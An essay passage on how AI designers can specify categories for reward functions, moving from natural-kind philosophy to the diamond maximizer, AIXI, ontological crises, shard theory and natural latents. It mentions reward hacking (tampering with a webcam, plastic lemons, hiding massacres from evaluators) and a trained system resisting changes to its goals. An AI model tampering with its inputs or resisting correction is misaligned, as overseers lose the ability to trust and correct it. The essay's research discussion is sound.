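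Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. W. V. Quine answered that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, and that evolution has probably given people a sense of similarity that roughly matches some real similarities. Neither answer applies directly to a neural network, which has its own tendencies in how it generalizes. A reward of 1 for cups until 2030 and for bowls afterwards fits every label the designers have collected, and so does a reward of 1 for cups at all times. If they write the reward as a formula, they can at least read which of the two they have chosen. The policy still learns from a finite number of rewards, so the robot trained on red cups could learn "red thing" instead of "cup".

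### Some properties are easier to mean

Lewis thought that the difference between green and grue lies in the world, not in people's habits. In his metaphysics, any set of actual or possible things has a property that belongs to exactly those things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar therefore share a property that nothing else has. There are far too many such properties to be of much use, so Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) singles out a minority as natural. Naturalness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and consisting entirely of carbon dioxide molecules with being a cappuccino.

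Lewis used this idea to explain how words get their meanings, as J. Robert G. Williams describes in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. An interpretation of a language has to fit the way people speak, but some interpretations are also more "eligible" because they give words more natural things to refer to. On this view, if people's use of "green" so far fits both green and grue, they mean green because it is the more natural property.

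Critics have asked what naturalness is. Lewis treats it as more or less basic, so he has little to offer anyone who doubts that green is special. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Maya Eddon and Christopher Meacham try to rebuild his theories, including his theory of reference, without perfectly natural properties. Brian Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that the usual account of Lewis's position is mistaken.

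The main problem for reward designers is that Lewis's proposal gives little help with the choices they face. Naturalness can rule out grue, but designers were unlikely to choose it anyway. It gives little reason to draw a boundary at vessel 20 rather than vessel 21, since neither boundary is physically significant. And a café whose robot makes cappuccinos needs the less natural category. Lewis can reply that fit with use also counts, but then someone needs to explain how to weigh naturalness against use.

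### Kinds without sharp edges

Philosophers once treated biological species as the best examples of natural kinds. On one widely used definition, due to the biologist Ernst Mayr, a species is a group of populations that interbreed with each other but not with other groups. The *Ensatina* salamanders of California don't fit this definition neatly. They live in a ring of mountains around the Central Valley, and neighboring populations interbreed most of the way around. Where the two ends of the ring meet in the south, the salamanders look different and seldom interbreed. Each population therefore seems to be the same species as the next, but the populations at the two ends seem to be different species. Geneticists have found that genes flow less smoothly around the ring than this description suggests, so some places for a dividing line may be better than others. But even with a complete record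 of which salamanders mate with which, we could not divide the ring into two groups that don't interbreed.

Species don't have anything like an atomic number either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no gene or sequence of genes belongs to all and only the members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster*. On most definitions, membership depends on ancestry or interbreeding. An animal that evolved on another planet wouldn't be a cat, however closely it resembled one. So a reward for finding cats is a reward for finding animals with a certain history, which a camera can't record.

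Richard Boyd's theory allows for kinds like these. It describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because certain mechanisms keep them together. In a species, these include interbreeding and the shared demands of a habitat. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, for example, because children inherit their build from their parents and extreme height usually brings serious illness. Unusual individuals occur, so no single property is necessary for membership and the edges of the kind are vague, but the cluster still supports predictions about its members. Chemical elements can fit the theory as a special case in which the laws of physics rule out intermediate cases.

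Carl Craver objects that people still rely on convention to decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type, or where one stops and the next begins. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the mechanisms and requires only that the cluster be stable. This avoids Craver's objection, but it seems to me less useful for designers, who need to understand the mechanism to predict when a cluster will break up.

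Training can itself separate properties that usually occur together. A lemon's yellow skin, shape, sour taste and seeds all result from how lemon trees develop, so in an orchard a test for yellow skin and the right shape works well. A system rewarded for each object that passes the test might do better by producing plastic lemons, which are yellow and the right shape but have no sour taste or seeds.

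### Many correct ways to sort

John Dupré accepts that natural kinds are real but denies that there is one correct list of them, a view he calls promiscuous realism. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, although botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré thinks both classifications pick out real similarities, and that the choice between them depends on what someone wants to know or do. Chemical categories also overlap. Benzyl alcohol reacts both as an alcohol and as a relative of benzene, and neither category contains the other.

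Dupré's view differs from conventionalism, the view that people create divisions between kinds rather than discover them. He holds that a florist can be wrong about whether a plant belongs with the florist's lilies. But a robot can't learn whether to use the florist's category or the botanist's just from someone pointing at a lily, so designers have to convey the purpose.

Purposes can also shape categories before anyone writes a reward. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes Masha, who has left the religion she was raised in but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" Someone with the same tastes who asked "spicy or not?" might end up eating something different. Aronowitz argues that for creatures with limited computing power, how they divide up possibilities is part of what they value. Similarly, if a kitchen robot's state records only "cup"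 or "no cup", its policy can't treat teacups and measuring cups differently.

### Categories as aids to inference

Some writers on rationality and AI judge categories by how well they support inference. People who hear that an animal is a dolphin can predict that it has fins, lungs and many other features they haven't checked. On this view, a category is part of a predictive model, so moving its boundary changes the predictions.

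A simple example shows how the choice of categories affects prediction error. Suppose a crate weighs a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, all equally likely. The best single guess is the average, 4.5, and the expected squared error (the average of the squared difference between guess and truth) is 5.25. If the crate is labelled "1–4" or "5–8", the best guess becomes 2.5 or 6.5 and the error falls to 1.25. If it is labelled "odd" or "even" instead, the error falls only to 5. Both labels rule out half the possible weights, but the range label reduces the error more because the remaining weights are close together.

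People sometimes have a reason to prefer the worse category. A factory might sort blue eggs, which contain a valuable metal, from red cubes, which don't, and pay its supplier more for each object labeled as an egg. An engineer with a stake in the supplier could profit by stretching "egg" to include some of the cubes, and the factory would then wear out its drills on those cubes. Defenders of the argument regard this as close to lying. That seems too strong if the engineer announces the new definition, because everyone can then adjust their expectations, though they still learn less from the label than before.

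Under this argument, which categories are useful can still depend on one's purposes. If the crates have to balance in pairs, "odd" and "even" may be the useful labels. Defenders of the argument accept that values determine which features are worth predicting. They claim only that the data then determine which categories best predict those features. "Poison" is a compact category for anyone who wants to predict human health, though it looks like an arbitrary list to a chemist with no interest in living things.

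A category can be a good target for a reward function even if we can infer almost nothing else about its members. For example, a rescue robot might need the category "things to take from one's home during a fire". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives this as an example of an arbitrary class, whose members share little beyond the property that defines it.

A category's success at prediction can also be partly circular. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, argue that once scientists adopt a category, they tend to emphasize similarities within it and differences from neighboring categories, so the evidence they collect favors it. They mention that chemists have proposed hundreds of alternatives to the standard periodic table, including one for earth scientists that groups elements by their geological behavior. But most of this disagreement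 is about how to arrange the elements, and it gives little reason to doubt that atoms with 79 protons belong together.

### Elements, organisms, artifacts and statuses

Gold is easy to specify on nearly all of these views. It has a hidden structure that a term can refer to, a fairly natural defining property, and a cluster of other properties that reliably occur together. Dupré would add only that a jeweler and a chemist may want different degrees of purity.

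The theories imply different ways to specify a kind of organism. Someone who follows Kripke and Putnam would point at a cat and ask for the same species, which works if biologists can say what makes two animals the same species. Someone who follows Boyd would test for many properties at once and expect some doubtful cases. This should work for pets and less well for salamanders in the middle of the ring. Dupré would choose a classification only after asking what the robot is for, such as catching mice or studying evolution.

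Cups and other artifacts are harder to define by pointing at examples, because they have no obvious hidden structure. But Putnam thinks that "pencil" works much as "gold" does. If people discovered that pencils had always been living organisms, they could say that pencils are organisms, so "pencil" can't simply mean "artifact for writing". He admits that the case is weaker than for "cat", since people do think they know roughly what makes something a pencil. Even if he is right about the word, his theory gives someone designing a reward function for cups little to measure. Boyd's may do better, since the size of hands and the habits of manufacturers keep cups fairly similar, although a change in fashion could make them less alike.

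A social status such as "licensed nurse" can't be detected from a person's internal structure, because two people with identical bodies and skills can differ in it. Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't help specify it either. Yet a status can be easy to specify, because an institution may keep a register that settles nearly every case. The membership test then has to consult the register, since a test based on camera images would accept anyone in the right uniform.

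Statuses and other social categories can also change when people use them. Ian Hacking observed that people accept or resist the labels they are given, and that their reactions can change who belongs to a category and what its criteria are. Classifying electrons has no such effect on them. If a hospital's scheduling system earned a reward for every patient who saw a nurse, managers could raise its score by giving more staff the title of nurse.

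## The diamond maximizer: defining a material when physics may be revised

Diamond should be about as easy to specify as gold. It has a known atomic structure, which chemists can describe without mentioning color, hardness or price. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky chose it for this reason when he posed the problem, in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmer may assume unlimited computing power.

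The program needs a utility function. Like a reward function, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but the agent uses it directly to choose between plans. Yudkowsky's version adds up the time each carbon atom spends covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons.

An early version of the page had "three" instead of "four", and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether that was right. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbors form graphite, so a perfect maximizer of the first formula could have filled the universe with graphite. Even the corrected formula doesn't match exactly what a mineralogist calls diamond. It counts the central atom of neopentane, a flammable gas, and the atoms inside lonsdaleite, a rare mineral with the same bonds in a different crystal arrangement. Yudkowsky accepts such mismatches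 as long as people would see whatever scores highest as diamond. Neopentane wouldn't score highest, because only one in five of its carbon atoms counts. Lonsdaleite scores as well as ordinary diamond, but few people would object to getting it instead.

Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is a simple target. If nobody can specify even this, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give an AI good goals. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented that he doubted specifying diamond was much easier than specifying good goals.

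In a simplified version, the agent's computer is sealed off from the world except for its inputs and outputs, and there are no similar agents to deal with. The main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means connecting the goal to whatever objects the agent's model of the world contains. Arbital's page *Ontology identification problem* describes two problems. The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can say that carbon has six protons and that protons consist of quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath quarks. Even if they knew the final physics, they would still have to find the diamonds in the agent's model, which may store them in a form that no human designed.

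### An agent that maximizes its inputs

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a webcam image, together with a number, the reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing these inputs in response to its actions. In simplified form, the formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) scores a policy π as

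V(π) = Σ w_ν · E_ν[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where the sum runs over every hypothesis ν, and E_ν is the average if ν is true and the agent follows π. The weight w_ν starts out proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. It then rises or falls depending on how well ν predicts the inputs. A hypothesis that takes ten fewer bits to write starts with 1,024 times the weight.

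*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when reward is averaged over environments in this way. No real computer can run AIXI, but a finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a set length and running time.

Neither version can pursue diamonds. Suppose AIXI's best hypothesis is a program that predicts the webcam's images perfectly. The programmers know what the program's output means, because it has the same format as the webcam's signal, but they know nothing about its internal structure. The program may contain a model of every atom in the room, yet there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program. Arbital gives an extreme case, a program that simulates a universe in which an advanced civilization predicts AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find the civilization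 and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if someone there had already estimated how many diamonds are around AIXI.

Rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds fails the same way as rewarding it for blue pixels, because the agent can get the most reward by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures. A later thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault also depends on the difference between a diamond and footage of one.

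*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI so that it can maximize a wide class of functions of its whole history of actions and inputs, not just rewards. Such a function could assign higher value to histories in which an X-ray analyzer reports diamond and a scale then reads five grams. But if a real diamond and a tampered analyzer produce the same history, the function must assign them the same value.

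Peter de Blanc acknowledges in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that goals of this type never lose their meaning when physics is revised, since the format of the inputs stays the same. He still finds them unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those changes.

### A universe made only of atoms

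An obvious repair is to give the agent hypotheses that people can read. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, written in one fixed format. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To count diamond, the agent looks for type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. It works as follows:

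1. It gives each possible atomic universe a starting probability.
2. It translates each universe into predicted inputs. (Arbital assumes that every simulated universe contains the agent's computer, and that a known rule converts simulated light on the webcam into data.)
3. It compares the predictions with its real inputs and updates the probabilities.
4. For each available action, it counts the future diamond in every universe and averages the counts by probability.
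5. It takes the action with the highest average.

In the real universe, the agent would eventually see the results of quantum experiments. A physicist would then give up classical atoms, but AIXI-atomic can only consider universes made of them. Since classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics, one of its hypotheses is a universe containing an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and sends the results to the webcam.

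Suppose this hypothesis takes 1,500 bits to describe, while a plain atomic universe takes 1,000, so that it starts out 2⁵⁰⁰ times less probable. This ratio halves each time an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely under the giant computer hypothesis as under the plain universe. After 500 such results the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 520 the giant computer is about a million times more probable.

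From then on, the agent counts diamond in the outer universe, where it believes the computer is, and chooses its actions for their effects there, even though that universe doesn't exist. A diamond ring in front of the webcam adds nothing to the count, because in the agent's model the ring is part of the simulation and contains no type-6 atoms. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, and such a prediction seems very hard to make, if it's possible at all.

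Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses isn't enough. Suppose the agent gives them a probability of 99.9999%, but its utility function counts no type-6 atoms in them and returns 0. Every action then has the same value in those universes, so the agent chooses its actions based only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance of an atomic universe, just as it would if quantum universes had never been among its hypotheses.

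Programmers today could build the agent around quantum fields instead, but physicists have known about those for only about a century, and another revision might break the goal again. The goal might break even without new physics. A practical agent would think about wings rather than every atom in an airplane when doing aerodynamics, and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about their underlying physics. A utility function written for the old representation could then fail to identify diamonds even though its designers' physics was correct.

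### What "carbon" meant

An agent that learns nuclear physics should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and keep counting them under the new description. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula that would make an agent do it.

An agent that has just discovered neutrons could rebind "carbon" in more than one way. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, about 1.1% have seven, and roughly one in a trillion has eight. Those with eight are carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same kinds of bonds. The agent could count every nucleus with six protons, as Yudkowsky does, or only those that also have six neutrons. Under the stricter rule, about 95% of the atoms inside a natural diamond would count, because an atom would qualify only if it and its four neighbors all had six neutrons. The old utility function doesn't determine which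 rule to use, because it doesn't mention neutrons.

The agent could know the mass and behavior of every carbon isotope and still have to decide which ones count toward diamond. More experiments won't settle this, but knowing what the diamonds are for would help. A jeweler has no reason to care about neutrons, but a maker of heat sinks does, because diamond made of nearly pure carbon-12 conducts heat better.

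Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and the ability to reason about means and ends, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities takes a position on chimpanzees, perhaps without meaning to.

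The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, which Arbital favors over having it average the possible answers. But "programmer" is also a category in the agent's model. If the goal describes programmers as things made of classical carbon, a revision to the agent's physics could leave it unable to identify either programmers or diamonds.

One commenter on Arbital's page thinks the whole problem is an artifact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which nobody expects to work for real goals. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its physics is revised, or its beliefs about the word might update along with its other beliefs. People seem to manage this way. Chemists, for example, could still identify carbon after Ernest Rutherford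 discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911. But this kind of learning doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts if the agent's experience never distinguished the isotopes.

### From four squares to five

Arbital's statement that nobody has a formula for rebinding seems a little unfair to de Blanc, who had proposed one for very small models in 2011. De Blanc calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent adopts a new model in which its old goal may not be well defined.

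The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model specifies how likely an action is to move the agent from one state to another, and what the agent is likely to observe in each state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for every state in the new model, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The new utility of a state s is then the average utility of those old states:

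U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) · U_old(t)

where the sum runs over every old state t.

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, from the old model to the new one. His program translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. If both maps are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The program makes the same comparison in the opposite direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe. It measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

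In de Blanc's example, an agent has a model of a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, but sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs and the utilities that follow from it. The last column applies the map to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing on the third square.

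| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it now prefers the fourth square and gets about half as much value for the third. Its designers may or may not have wanted this. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the square next to the right end, so they didn't need to say which they meant. Carbon-14 raises the same difficulty, because two descriptions that used to refer to the same thing no longer do in the new model.

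De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. The method doesn't handle new sensors or continuous quantities. The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal.

More recent work takes other approaches. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between one model's variables and another's. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, let each hypothesis describe physical states in its own terms, then work out which computations the universe is running under that hypothesis. A goal that refers only to computations could still apply after the model of physics changes from atoms to quantum fields. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) summarizes the underlying view that the existence of something depends on whether a particular computation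 runs anywhere in the universe, in any way. This may suit goals about minds better than goals about materials, because taken literally, it seems to count a detailed enough simulation of a diamond as a real diamond.

### Easy and hard revisions

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have been treating several different problems as one. In the easiest cases, a "bridge law" connects an old category to a new one, as when physicists explain heat as the motion of molecules. The discovery that carbon atoms have six protons looks like one of these cases.

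Specifying a category is harder when it corresponds to many different things at a lower level. A human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain although their brains differ, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. No single law covers all the cases, so the agent needs more observations or some grasp of the theory. Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases are those in which a new theory replaces the old concepts altogether. Newton and Einstein both explain the motion of the planets, but they don't mean the same thing by "mass". The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that no logical rule converts one concept into the other.

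Sometimes an agent's new model keeps the same level of detail but covers more of the world. Suppose an agent drives people to work because this helps the local economy. After it learns astronomy, one car journey no longer makes a measurable difference to the total. The agent should ignore what it has learned, but a language program that has seen only letters and then discovers punctuation should use it. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent could simulate its work under both models and keep the one with the higher success rate. This is risky because the change may have broken the measure of success, and Pärnpuu concedes that a broken measure might still return results.

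Social categories can also change. The definition of "person" once excluded slaves in many places, and a machine built on that definition would now seem monstrous. Some goals, such as fighting disease by eliminating witches, have no proper counterpart in a better model, and preserving them would be a mistake.

Pärnpuu also reports that the researcher Stuart Armstrong ranks ontological crises by how dangerous they are. In his ranking, an agent that can't make sense of the world at all poses no danger. He rates the danger highest when the crisis adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would find this hard to detect.

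The classification works well for past revisions, where we can compare the two theories. It is less useful in advance, since the programmers of AIXI-atomic couldn't have known which kind of revision was coming. Diamond may fit more than one category. Carbon's six protons are easy to accommodate, but de Blanc notes that atoms aren't clearly defined objects in quantum physics. Pärnpuu accepts that most real cases are mixed, and is inclined to think researchers will eventually unify the problems, because there seems to be no reason to think each type follows a different reality.

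### Training on diamonds instead of defining them

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed training an AI to pursue diamonds without defining "diamond". The designers would start with a neural network that had already acquired some internal concept of diamond by learning from large amounts of data and imitating people. They would reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. If "diamond" is the concept that best separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones, training should strengthen decision rules that use it. Turner calls these learned influences on decisions "shards". Later tasks, such as mazes and chess games, would also end with a diamond, so that more advanced abilities developed around the same concept.

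Under this plan, nobody has to say how pure a diamond must be or which isotopes count. The system seeks typical diamonds, much as people who like diamonds do without knowing any chemistry. Turner expects that once the system is clever enough to understand its own training, it will resist any change that would lead it to acquire fewer diamonds.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, and Turner replied there point by point. Soares argued that training focused on diamonds wouldn't produce a general intelligence. He also argued that training that required intelligence would promote other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner answered that the mazes and chess games already require thought, and agreed that other goals would form alongside the one for diamonds.

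Soares also expected near misses, such as a system that values glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these goals would replace the diamond goal rather than accompany it, but accepted that the right goal might fail to form and called this a primary way the plan could fail. Human judgment could make the problem worse, because people who reward a system for finding diamonds will probably favor cut gems over plain industrial slabs, and the system may learn that preference.

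Soares and Turner disagree mainly about what happens when the system starts to reflect on its own conflicting motives. Soares thinks the outcome depends heavily on how it resolves the conflicts, so a motive that was strong in training may not survive. Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject a plan that leads to fewer of them. That follows if diamonds still dominate its decisions when it begins to reflect, which is in doubt. One commenter thought the motives most closely tied to planning, such as seeking power, would have the advantage.

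Others in the discussion argued about human evolution, which favored people who had more children. One asked whether people stop having children as they become cleverer and more powerful. Another replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, while people use contraception and spend money on other things they enjoy. The comparison is loose, because evolution, unlike a designer, can't adjust the training, but it suggests that by-products of training can displace the original target once new options appear.

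Soares's last objection was that Turner had changed the problem. Yudkowsky wanted to know how to aim an agent at one exact target, and a system that makes a lot of diamond while also pursuing other things doesn't show how to do that. Turner never claimed to solve the original problem and considers it badly chosen. Turner thinks that an agent devoted to maximizing a single quantity is "anti-natural", and that assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to study designs that are probably impossible to align.

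Learning the concept from examples removes the need to write down a formula for carbon, but the system's model of the world can still change. Turner lists one such change as an open question. A system might represent itself as a robot with a body, and later discover that it is running on servers in many places. If its training rewarded it for being near diamonds, it would have to settle whether "near" means near the robot or near the servers.

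## The flower: finding an object's boundary from statistics

Turner's plan assumes that a network trained on enough data will already have something like the human concept of a diamond. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has tried to work out when different minds will share a concept, and one of his early problems was about a single object.

Suppose a computer simulates a garden molecule by molecule, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. Wentworth asks for code that can later draw a box around that flower, render a picture of it without the background, or list the particles inside it. The code may return an error once the flower has rotted away, but until then it should track the same object a person would.

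The obvious rules for tracking the flower fail. The code can't just track the molecules that were inside the boundary at the start, because a living flower replaces most of them. It can't track the place, because someone may move the pot. If it looks for whatever resembles the original, it will lose the flower when the bud opens, or switch to a neighboring flower of the same variety. If it follows the connected region of dense matter, it will count the water as part of the flower when someone dunks the flower in a bucket. A rule based on DNA would exclude the water, but it can't separate two clones, and it doesn't work for a teacup, which has no DNA.

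### Details that stay inside

Wentworth's proposal relies on how little of a flower's detail affects anything far away. The flower's shape changes the path of raindrops and the image on a visitor's retina. The exact positions of its cells make almost no difference to either, because random motion in the air wipes out the traces. Let X be everything inside the boundary, Y everything far away, and f(X) a summary of the inside. The summary is sufficient if

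P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who knows the summary can't predict the far-away things any better by learning the rest of X.

The boundary encloses a region at each moment, so it can move. Suppose someone carries a potted flower across the garden. The flower's shape, color and position take 10,000 bits to record, and the arrangement of its cells takes another 10 million. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary needs about 10,000 bits. If the boundary stays behind, the flower starts inside it and ends up outside. The cells keep their arrangement during the move, so the earlier arrangement inside the boundary predicts the later one outside it, and the summary has to include the 10 million bits as well. Wentworth proposes that the flower is whatever lies inside a boundary that is a local minimum, meaning any slightly different boundary would need a longer summary.

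This deals with the earlier cases. Replacing the flower's molecules doesn't matter because the new ones take over the old arrangement, and water hides the internal detail about as well as air does. The code only needs a model in which the cells have some lasting arrangement, without specifying which one, and this is roughly what people assume about flowers.

Wentworth acknowledges several gaps. A strange boundary that also followed every particle the flower had touched might need an even shorter summary, so he would also penalize the boundary's complexity. The proposal also depends on uncertainty, and an observer who knew every molecule in a deterministic garden would have none. He suggests that such an observer could ask what would change if someone intervened on the flower. He calls the idea formalizable but not yet formalized, and recommends testing it first on a simulated wave, which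 also keeps its identity while its molecules change.

### Petals, air and plastic chairs

One reader pointed out that a petal is an object too, so the code might not pick out the whole flower when that is what the user meant. Wentworth agrees that the petal's boundary is another local minimum, and answers that the user's starting outline determines which one the code finds. The reader also mentioned "this cubic meter of air", which people can easily point to. Wentworth replies that nobody can say where that cubic meter is five minutes later. It could be the same place, the same molecules, or the region the wind has carried along. He concludes that it isn't an object that lasts over time.

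The reader's broader objection was that people divide up the world according to what they do and care about. Wentworth accepts that people switch between thinking of a flower, its petals and its cells as the problem requires. He thinks their purposes determine which far-away things matter to them, and so which boundary they use. But he doesn't think this makes every boundary equally good. He says no culture has a word for the north half of a flower. If one did, he would guess that the north half got more sun and so carried information about something else of interest.

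The boundary of the seat is harder to find in a one-piece plastic chair, because nothing in the plastic marks where the seat ends. Wentworth tentatively suggests that people track the chair and locate the seat relative to it, which works as long as the chair keeps its shape.

If only some boundaries are local minima, a rough outline should be enough, since the code can adjust it to the nearest one. But there may be too many candidates for this to work. Another reader gave the example of the flower minus one particular cell, and Wentworth accepted that this is also a well-defined object that a person could keep track of. Each cell then gives another candidate, as each doubtful droplet did for Unger's cloud, and no hand-drawn outline can choose among millions of them. For most rewards it wouldn't matter which candidate the code chose, but a reward per flower would still need a counting rule,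 such as Lewis's idea of treating almost identical things as one.

### Wanting ghosts to be happy

Wentworth also argues, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), that people mostly value latent variables in their models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than arrangements of molecules or signals from their eyes. A latent variable is a quantity that is inferred, not observed directly.

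People also care about the real values of these variables, not just their own estimates of them. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but in some worlds mass killings never reach the news, so the pictures don't show them. The AI may then learn that the person prefers that massacres stay hidden.

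The AI should therefore aim at the real thing, but some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts that person's model of the world will predict badly, but a better model may have no variable for ghosts, which would leave the preference with nothing to apply to, much as AIXI-atomic's goal had nothing to count in a quantum universe. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables someone values, and what makes such a correspondence right.

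The ghost example may make the problem look worse than it usually is. A woman who stops believing in ghosts will still want to protect her family, because most of her values never depended on ghosts. But her past behavior may not settle what to do about the values that did. If she used to light incense for the ghosts, she may also have done it to fit in with her neighbors, or because she likes the smell. Her behavior also can't show how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

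Trees are an easier case, because even an alien could notice that they form a repeating pattern and that examining one helps to predict others. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this observation. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims: that most physical systems have a short summary containing all the information that is relevant far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same ones. If all three are true, designers who want an AI to care about flowers can expect it to have a matching concept, whatever its architecture.

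### When two models must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result that bears on the third claim. Alice and Bob each model the same environment. They agree on how to divide some of their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probability to every combination of the two. The latent variables in their models may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

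The answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if any one patch reveals it. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate, since people usually want a model to explain why their observations are correlated.

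Their main theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. The reasoning for two observations is short:

1. Bob's variable mediates, so for any given value of it, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. Alice's variable is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ each give its value, and they always give the same one.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies.
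4. So for any given value of Bob's variable, Alice's has just one possible value.

Alice therefore has her guarantee if her variable is a natural latent, and only then, because the guarantee has to hold for every mediating variable that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which would be an odd model but satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing X₁ again. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition.

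If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, their variables determine each other and differ only in their labels. Otherwise Bob's variable may contain extra information. The theorem shows that a translation exists but not what it is, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents. Finding this out could be most of the work for someone designing a reward, because an AI's variable for "flower" may be a complicated function of millions of numbers inside a network.

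### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Suppose a gas has settled in a sealed container, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Collisions scramble everything else, so someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

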